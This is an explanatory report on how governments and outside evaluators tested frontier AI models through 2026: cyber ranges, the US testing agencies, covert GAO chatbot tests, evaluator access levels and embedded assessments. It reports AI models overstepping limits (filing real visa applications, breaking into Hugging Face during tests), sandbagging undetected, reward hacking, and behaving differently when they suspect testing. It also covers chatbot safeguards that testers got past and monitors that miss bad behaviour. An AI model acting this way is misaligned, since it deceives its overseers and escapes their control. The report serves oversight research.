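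Even with these reservations, the change since April is very large. The best result then was three successes in ten on a weak network with a planted route. Eight months later, it was success in every completed run on a much stronger network. The setup mistake makes it hard to say how well the models would do from outside, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the same head start as the other two models.

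### One set of tests for rival companies

A government body that tests several companies' models can avoid much of the bias that limited OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, since no company can set itself easier questions. On the institute's expert-level cyber challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The first two scores are too close to rank with confidence, but both are clearly higher than GPT-5.4's.

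The institute can also publish comparisons between models that their makers have no reason to publish themselves. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have before an ability that one company controls becomes available to anyone who downloads a model.

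The findings can quickly reach the people who need them. On the day of the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that frontier models' progress changes the risks for all organisations. The results also supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. That support matters because Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra had been less alarming.

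The hardest test has so far been run only on OpenAI models, so it does not yet offer the comparison between companies that makes a hub most useful. The institute expects to test other companies' models later. Until then, nobody can tell from Zero Energy whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or whether its rivals' models would do just as well. The Trends Report does not fill the gap in other areas, such as which company's model gives the most help with biology, because it is meant to show general trends and does not compare particular models or developers.

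Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. Ilott and Leung explain that results often contain sensitive material, and the institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. But the missing information makes the institute's influence hard to judge. If a model is missing from its published results, the company may have refused to take part, or the institute may have tested the model and kept the results private.

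According to Constantin, the institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release for the Zero Energy test, starting on 10 November. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber work and extra vetting for customers who wanted fewer restrictions. The public learned of the institute's result two weeks later. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards partly because of the institute's findings, but it also had its own evidence that the model was dangerous, and had already rated the previous version Critical in September.

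## How does the US government test models?

The United States has spread model testing over several bodies, unlike Britain, which put its testers in one institute. It rearranged those bodies more than once during 2026. A small center in the Commerce Department holds the testing agreements with the companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, has a leading role in a newer, classified scheme that covers only hacking. Since October, a White House task force has demanded reports from companies whose models misbehave. Congress's own auditor also tested four public chatbots covertly.

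### Agreements with five companies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), like the UK institute, tests models under agreements with their developers. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include some frontier developers.

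On 5 May 2026 the center announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before and after release, as well as joint research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the two older partnerships continue on updated terms. The center had renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan.

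By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that the companies had not released. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. But NIST does not break the total down by company, subject or length, and a few days of automated questions may count the same as a month of expert work. The total shows that companies cooperate, but it is a poor measure of how thorough the tests are.

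The center is small for this job. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August 2026 CNN report by Hadas Gold, put its staff at roughly 30, a third of its British counterpart's, and its funding at under $15 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) gives a lower funding figure of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The center's duties also have no basis in statute, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July. An administration can therefore shrink or reassign them without asking Congress.

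### Borrowed experts

Thirty people cannot include specialists in every kind of weapon, so the center borrows them from other agencies. It does this through the TRAINS Taskforce (the letters stand for Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
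- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security and, within it, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce, which covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. Its members jointly develop new tests and assess risks, and they hold red-teaming exercises. They can join the center's evaluations of company models, and they regularly give feedback on them.

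This arrangement is sensible because a company deals with one office, the center, which can call in a weapons laboratory when a test needs one. The NSA and the Energy Department also don't each have to negotiate their own access. But the arrangement depends on the center being free to talk to the rest of the government, and the White House restricted that in 2026.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

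On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order that created a second route for testing, run by different agencies. It gave those agencies 60 days to write a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary scheme around it. A model that reaches the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

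| Step | Who takes it under the order |
|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified cyber benchmark | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Determine the threshold for a covered frontier model | The NSA's director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department |
| Ask whether a model in development is covered | The developer, if it chooses |
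| Give the government early access to a covered model | The developer, if it chooses |
| Select the "trusted partners" that get the model early | The developer and the government together |
| Release the model | The developer |

The order includes the Commerce Department only through NIST's director, whom the three lead agencies must consult. It does not mention the US center, although the center already had agreements with five companies and had completed dozens of tests. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the administration has cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the three lead agencies, and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. These losses probably leave much of the technical work to the NSA.

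The order is less clear about the NSA director's role than the table suggests. One sentence requires the agencies to build the benchmark, determine the threshold, and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next gives "such a determination" to the director. The natural reading is that the director decides the threshold and, presumably, which models have crossed it. But in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, described the director's power as deciding when to share the assessments. On either reading, the director has wide discretion because the order defines a covered model only by its advanced cyber abilities.

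The order allows the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The period ends when those partners get the model, even if the public release comes much later. If a company plans to give its model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public three weeks later, the government could have it from 1 September. The company could also offer a shorter period, such as five days.

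Before any of this, someone must determine whether the model is covered. The order lets a developer ask the government, but it sets no deadline for a reply and does not specify what access the government needs to decide. A company that has not seen the classified threshold cannot determine for itself whether its model is covered.

A full 30 days would still be much longer than the three or four days that Apollo Research and the UK institute had with OpenAI's Astra models. The order also requires protections for the developer, covering confidentiality, computer security, intellectual property and leaks by insiders. Companies would be reluctant to hand over an unreleased model without these protections.

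The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service says it could miss a dangerous model if the developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a target, and that the agencies have to do the work from existing budgets.

The largest gap is that the benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help design a new pathogen would not be covered. Tests for biological and chemical weapons still depend on the center, its voluntary agreements and the experts it borrows.

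### The center stops publishing

The trouble between the center and the White House began before Trump signed the order. A few days after the center announced its May agreements, it deleted the announcement from its website. Hadas Gold's sources told CNN that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the coming order. Gold does not report that the agreements ended. The White House also told the center to step back, stop communicating with the public, and not meet with other agencies. That is a severe restriction on a body that chairs an interagency taskforce, although it is unclear how long it lasted or whether it applied to TRAINS.

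The limits on publication became public on 9 June, when Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises his article, which relied on unnamed sources and said that administration officials had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect.

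Senator Budd objected on 26 June in his letter to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported giving the NSA a role but argued that public findings help outside researchers and American companies, and he asked the two men to let the center publish as much as possible. As examples, he cited the center's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the latest published on 1 May.

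Those examples weaken the case for a general halt. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the center can test them without an agreement and has no developer's secrets to protect. Businesses can also use a report on such a model, because they can download the model themselves. A report on an unreleased American model is far more sensitive, and the 2024 agreements never included a commitment to publish one.

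Despite the halt, the center and the UK institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July. But in August members of Congress asked why the center's public reports had stopped, and in November ABC News still said the center had stopped publishing its research. By then the "pause" had lasted five months, three of them after the agencies had finished the framework that was supposed to be the reason for it.

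The center also lost two directors. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left in April after four days, reportedly pushed out. CyberScoop reported that his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of NIST then took over as acting director. The center's testers may have kept working as before, but a body without a permanent head is badly placed to defend its role against larger agencies.

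Officials disagreed about what that role should be. According to Hadas Gold, some in the administration wanted to send testing through the NSA. Others replied that only the center had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would complicate the work. Much of the industry also favored the center for its technical expertise and existing agreements.

### A finished framework that stays secret

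The agencies' 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the tests were ready (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day. This all came within days of OpenAI and Anthropic disclosing that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing.

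Later that month, the NSA's deputy director discussed the programme in public. DiMolfetta reported that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but that the deputy director did not name the companies taking part. Although the order offers early access only to covered models, the agency has a practical reason to ask for more, because nobody can tell whether a model is over the threshold without testing it. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, which raises the separate question of how far companies should trust it.

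Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the framework's text. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the lawsuit on 3 September. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still not public. The government then released 132 pages of records, which the group gave to Marcus, an AI researcher and critic. His post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

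There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, as the UK institute does with its most sensitive tasks. Disclosing which companies take part, how many days they grant, or which office receives the results seems much less likely to cause harm. Without those facts, neither Congress nor the public can tell whether every leading developer takes part.

In August, people familiar with the matter told Hadas Gold that there was also still much confusion inside AI companies about which types of model the government would review. Defenders of the approach reply that the technology changes so quickly that fixed rules could soon be out of date. That is a fair reason to revise the rules often, but it does not explain why the current version has to be secret.

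### The Clayton task force

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). By mid-October the US center had a matching name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In early October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

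An accident prompted its first action. Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications filed in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

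The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, in mid-October. It also chose Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. If the task force's 120-day period began at that meeting, it ends in mid-February 2027.

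The demand for reports sounds compulsory, but companies can choose whether to follow the guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the meeting. It describes practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training.

Incident reports could reveal dangers that planned tests miss because nobody thought of them in advance. Few testers would have written a scenario in which a broken practice form leads to real visa applications. But a report depends on the company noticing the incident and deciding that it counts, and the government hears of it only afterwards. In the visa case, the model filed applications in May and August, and the public did not learn of them until October.

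Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior officials at the US center would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited those two to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions.

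On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two former government officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence or mute the center's findings. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps funding. The remaining staff would also find it harder to run tests if the three officials were the center's best technical people, but nobody has published the three officials' names.

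By November 2026 a large American developer might therefore deal with the center on general testing, the NSA on hacking ability, the Defense Department's research office on incidents, and the White House on all three subjects. This might work if the offices share what they learn. But the developer could also receive conflicting requests, and a worrying result might reach an office with no expert who can interpret it.

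### An auditor that did not ask first

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested products that anyone could use, so it needed no agreement with a developer. It began the work after a request to review the malicious use of AI, and ran its tests covertly in spring 2026. GAO released the results to the public on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*.

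GAO's staff consulted experts and chose two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and sabotage meant to cause economic damage. They relied on usage statistics to identify the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026, which were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They then randomly assigned each chatbot to one of the scenarios and labeled the chatbots A to D in the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

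The safeguards of all four chatbots reacted to the testers' requests, but the testers still obtained a plan from each in less than 12 hours. GAO used its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. None of the information was new, but according to GAO, the chatbots put it together in hours rather than weeks or months.

This is strong evidence that the safeguards on four leading products could fail in the spring of 2026. It doesn't show which product was safest, because each chatbot faced only one scenario and the letters hide which company's product gave which answer. Four successes in four attempts also don't show how often an ordinary user would succeed, and GAO notes that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience. The summary mentions no comparison group working without AI, which would have shown how much time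 the chatbots saved.

GAO's approach does have a clear advantage over testing before release. The companies did not know about the tests, so they could not prepare for them. Their account checks and monitoring were also running as they do for real customers, which is often not the case before release.

The approach is slow, though. GAO tested in the spring, dated its report 16 October and released it a month later. By then, Anthropic alone had published system cards for three newer generations of models. Officials from the four companies generally told GAO they would keep improving their products' safety, but readers can't tell from the published results whether any of them fixed the problems GAO found. An auditor working this way also can't start until a model is on sale, when people who want to misuse it have access too.

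## How much access do testers need?

GAO's staff had the same access as any customer. That was enough to show that the safeguards on four chatbots could fail, since this took only one success against each. Testers who want to show that a model is safe need far more access, because finding no problems means little if they could not examine the parts of the system where a problem might be. Yet as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no better access than an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues.

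### Seven levels of access

| Access | What testers can learn | What they still miss | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | How the product behaves with its real safeguards running | Abilities hidden by refusals; any danger before release | Anyone, including GAO |
| Pre-release model | Problems the company can still fix before launch | Abilities hidden by refusals; later changes to the model | The UK institute, the US center, some contractors and non-profits |
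| Safeguards-off model | What the model is able to do | Whether the model is holding back; how well the safeguards work | The UK institute, the US center, METR, SecureBio |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model suspects a test or plans to deceive | Anything the model does not write down | Apollo Research; government institutes in a few collaborations |
| Internal documents | How the company trained, tested and protected the model | Whether the documents are accurate and complete | Government institutes in a few collaborations |
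| White-box access | Signs of what is going on inside the model | How the company uses and supervises the model | Mainly the companies' own staff |
| Embedded assessment | How the company's systems and procedures work in practice | Whatever the agreed scope leaves out | METR and Redwood Research |

Companies can grant these levels in any combination. A tester might read internal documents, for instance, without ever using a safeguards-off model.

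Removing a model's safeguards stops it refusing testers' requests, but it may still do badly on purpose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could underperform on tests without even specialised monitors noticing. Much of what researchers know about such behaviour comes from reading models' written reasoning, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS. Charnock and colleagues also cite a METR finding that monitors watching AI agents for bad behaviour caught, on average, 52% of it without seeing the agents' reasoning and 80% with it. Red teams are not monitors, but the gap gives some idea of how much testers can miss when they see only what a model does.

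Written reasoning is an incomplete record, though. Astra can do more without writing any reasoning than GPT-5.6 could, and it has more control over what it writes. Training can also make the reasoning less reliable. Anthropic reported that a technical error made a model's rewards depend partly on its private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write whatever earns a reward, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. Testers could not have spotted the error from the reasoning alone. They would have needed the training records, which is a good reason to show them internal documents.

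White-box access lets researchers study the activity inside a model, or train it further to see what abilities emerge. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which shows only a model's outputs. Black-box tests can establish that a model behaves in a certain way, but methods that look inside can help explain why, and so give greater confidence in a claim that the model is safe. In the bakery example, the cakes would taste equally bad whether the model lacked the right recipe or withheld it because it had detected the judges.

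Anthropic used white-box methods to estimate how often Claude Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested affected a real choice, which an outsider with only black-box access could not have done. But the estimate did not show whether the suspicion made the model's behaviour better or worse, so white-box methods still leave some questions unanswered.

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" that link auditors' access to the confidence an audit can provide. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and want the leading companies to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and let them rely less on the company's word. They consider the top two levels not yet technically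 feasible.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

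Well before companies sell a model, their staff use it to write code, run experiments and help train other models, often giving it considerable freedom and access to sensitive systems. A model built only for internal use may never reach an outside tester, because outside tests are usually prompted by a planned public release.

The danger also depends on the company's procedures. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the tests during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and testing the model would not have revealed that gap. Anthropic reports that it isolates only some of its internal agents from other systems. Whether this is safe depends on what the other agents can reach and how closely anyone watches them.

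Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive people and tell when it is being tested could look harmless to testers and behave differently afterwards. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. Testers who received only the finished model could have measured the higher rate, but they could not have determined when it rose or what in the training caused the increase.

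According to Charnock and colleagues, a model's written reasoning may reveal a hidden goal partway through training and later stop mentioning it, even if the tendency remains. They also describe "Hacker-Opus", an Anthropic model that had learned to seek rewards in unintended ways. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

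Testers still need the final checkpoint, since customers will use that version, but companies could easily offer earlier ones as well. They can connect testers to a saved checkpoint just as they would to a finished model, and the tests can run alongside training without delaying the release. AISI has suggested testing whenever a model in training beats the previous best, after major updates, and when outside research makes it easier to get more capability out of existing models. This would solve much of the timing problem, but it would not show outsiders how the company supervises its own agents.

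### What testers can conclude from a few days

A large number of runs cannot make up for a lack of time. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra and ran one task 10,000 times, which was enough to put the rate of false labels between about 0.1% and 0.3%. Another 10,000 runs would not have made the result more convincing, because Astra so often suspected it was being tested. Apollo would have needed time to read the transcripts, work out what gave the test away, build a more realistic one and try again.

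The UK institute also has limited time. Running its automated tests, model-specific tests and expert red teaming one after another could take longer than even the 30 days that the US order allows for covered models.

The institute got a strong result from Zero Energy in four days, but it had spent five months building the range beforehand, and a model either completes the attack or doesn't. A short period of access can therefore be enough to answer a question that testers have prepared, provided the answer is easy to recognise. It gives them little chance to investigate anything unexpected. IAPS names Apollo Research, METR and the US center among the testers that lack the time and access for rigorous work.

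Brundage and colleagues found that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them, so the results of even a thorough test may be out of date.

### The embedded assessments of 2026

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work. They usually sit in the company's offices, where they can try out internal systems, question staff and read unpublished documents. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

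METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks red teaming some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR judged that some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. This supports having testers work inside the company, because a copy built for remote testers might have left out the relevant details, and the testers could not easily have checked the copy against the original.

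The pilot had a narrow scope. METR does not mention assessing what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether the right person sees it in time to prevent harm. Companies also change their monitoring constantly, so much of what testers find in March may not apply to the system in December.

The next assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to form an independent view of what the agents had done and why. OpenAI had planned for two days, but the visit grew longer as the investigators asked for more complete records. Being on site made it easier to ask how the company had put the data together.

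The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The three of them had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, far more than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation. They still produced a public account of those agents' conduct and motives, and METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. But gaps of this size make the investigation better at showing what some agents did than at ruling out what others might have done.

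In October, METR (2026) reported on a third exercise, more like the one at Anthropic. One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they too found new weaknesses. Outsiders have thus found problems in both companies' monitoring systems within three weeks and with very little staff time, which suggests that a longer search would find more.

### The promises and the first pilots

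In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues describe as ongoing. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

None of this specified how much an embedded evaluator would see. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Besides setting conditions on independence, it calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, and to have candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees. It allows exceptions to protect customers' and other third parties' data.

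OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will get samples of checkpoints and monitoring records.
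- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the pilot's terms unusually clearly. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one internal-only model, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They cannot publish results about internal-only models, although the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

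Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that nobody could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. They can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

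OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary pilots but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's, which supports his conclusion. The pilots are still a large improvement on earlier access. Apollo will have gone from three days with Astra to four months inside the company.

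### Secrets, security and the value of access

Companies have reasons to be careful about granting access. Someone who steals a remote tester's login details might get access to the model's weights or tamper with its controls. Working on site reduces that risk, but testers in the building will see and overhear things unrelated to their task, including how engineers solve problems that rivals are still working on.

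Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage the security risks of giving testers access with precautions from other industries. Testers could use the company's computers in a locked room, while the company logs what they open and checks what they take away. European Central Bank inspectors work in secured offices and can read a bank's systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts inspect a rival's source code on the rival's secured machines. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. Under a similar rule, an embedded tester might be less likely to take secrets to a rival than one of the company's own engineers, who may be able to join a rival without waiting.

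Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers also need to keep some of their questions private, because a test loses its value once the developer can prepare for it. Locked rooms and company laptops protect the developer, but they could expose the testers' questions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) look instead at safeguards for remote testing that would protect both sides. Apollo Research proposes that an outsider examine the sensitive material and publish only a conclusion. This keeps the secrets safe, but the public has to trust the outsider's judgement without seeing the evidence.

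Embarrassment is harder to guard against. An assessor may find that a system the company has praised in public does not work, and a court could order the release of the assessor's records. While the scheme is voluntary, only companies that take part run these risks. Charnock and colleagues say companies will largely have to accept this, because assurance is worth something only if it might turn up bad news. They do suggest letting companies correct factual errors and redact sensitive details. They also mention a clause that would let a company withdraw before publication, which is less convincing because, if companies used it, the public would see only the assessments that went well.

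Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) rightly warns against judging these arrangements by access alone. The three investigators at OpenAI had more access than almost any outsider before them, but they still had incomplete records and could not question the model. To turn access into evidence, testers also need to choose what they examine, have time to analyse it, and be free to publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, and recommend that companies explain any refusal of access to the evaluator. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which would let readers judge how much weight to give a clean result.

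## What does classified knowledge add?

Even a tester with an employee's access to a model has to recognise a dangerous answer. An expert from a university or a company can do that in most subjects, but many of the facts that make an answer about nuclear weapons dangerous are secret by law, and the people who know them mostly work for governments or government laboratories.

Evaluators can't check a weapon design by trying it, as the judges in the bakery example could taste the cakes, so someone who already knows the right answer has to mark it. OpenAI used no classified information in its nuclear tests of its o1 model in 2024, so it could not assess some of the steps in developing a weapon. It concluded that o1 could not give meaningful help, but warned that this judgement was limited by what it could test. It wrote that a full evaluation would need the US Energy Department, which looks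 after the country's nuclear weapons.

### Clearances and the "born secret" rule

A security clearance is a government's permission to see secrets up to a certain level, usually granted after a background investigation. The holder also needs a work-related reason to see any particular secret.

Most classified information in the US is secret because an official decided that disclosing it would harm national security. The US Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The Energy Department issues its own clearances for access to it, known as Q and L.

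The rule can affect people who have never seen a government document. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. The post suggests that the same law could affect AI developers. If a model trained only on public material worked out a correct design, its answer might be Restricted Data. A company testing for this ability could end up with nuclear secrets on its ordinary computers and no employee with the clearance to recognise them.

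### How Anthropic worked with the nuclear agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

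After a year of this work, the two sides began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the result on 21 August 2025. The difficulty was that NNSA could not hand over its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they got around this:

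1. NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless.
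4. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic then made improvements, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

Anthropic therefore wrote most of the test questions, but the agency decided what counted as a right answer.

In preliminary tests, the classifier labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, so every error was a concerning prompt that it missed. These errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, which means about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. In a set of 300, the classifier would have missed about 11 of 219 concerning prompts and labeled all 81 harmless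 ones correctly.

A classifier that flags none of 81 harmless prompts could still have a false alarm rate of almost 4%. Even a lower rate would be a problem, because real conversations about nuclear topics are overwhelmingly harmless. If one in a thousand were concerning, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about ten harmless conversations for every concerning one it caught.

The classifier did produce false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but Anthropic gives no detection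 rate for real use, and harmful conversations that the classifier missed would be hard to find.

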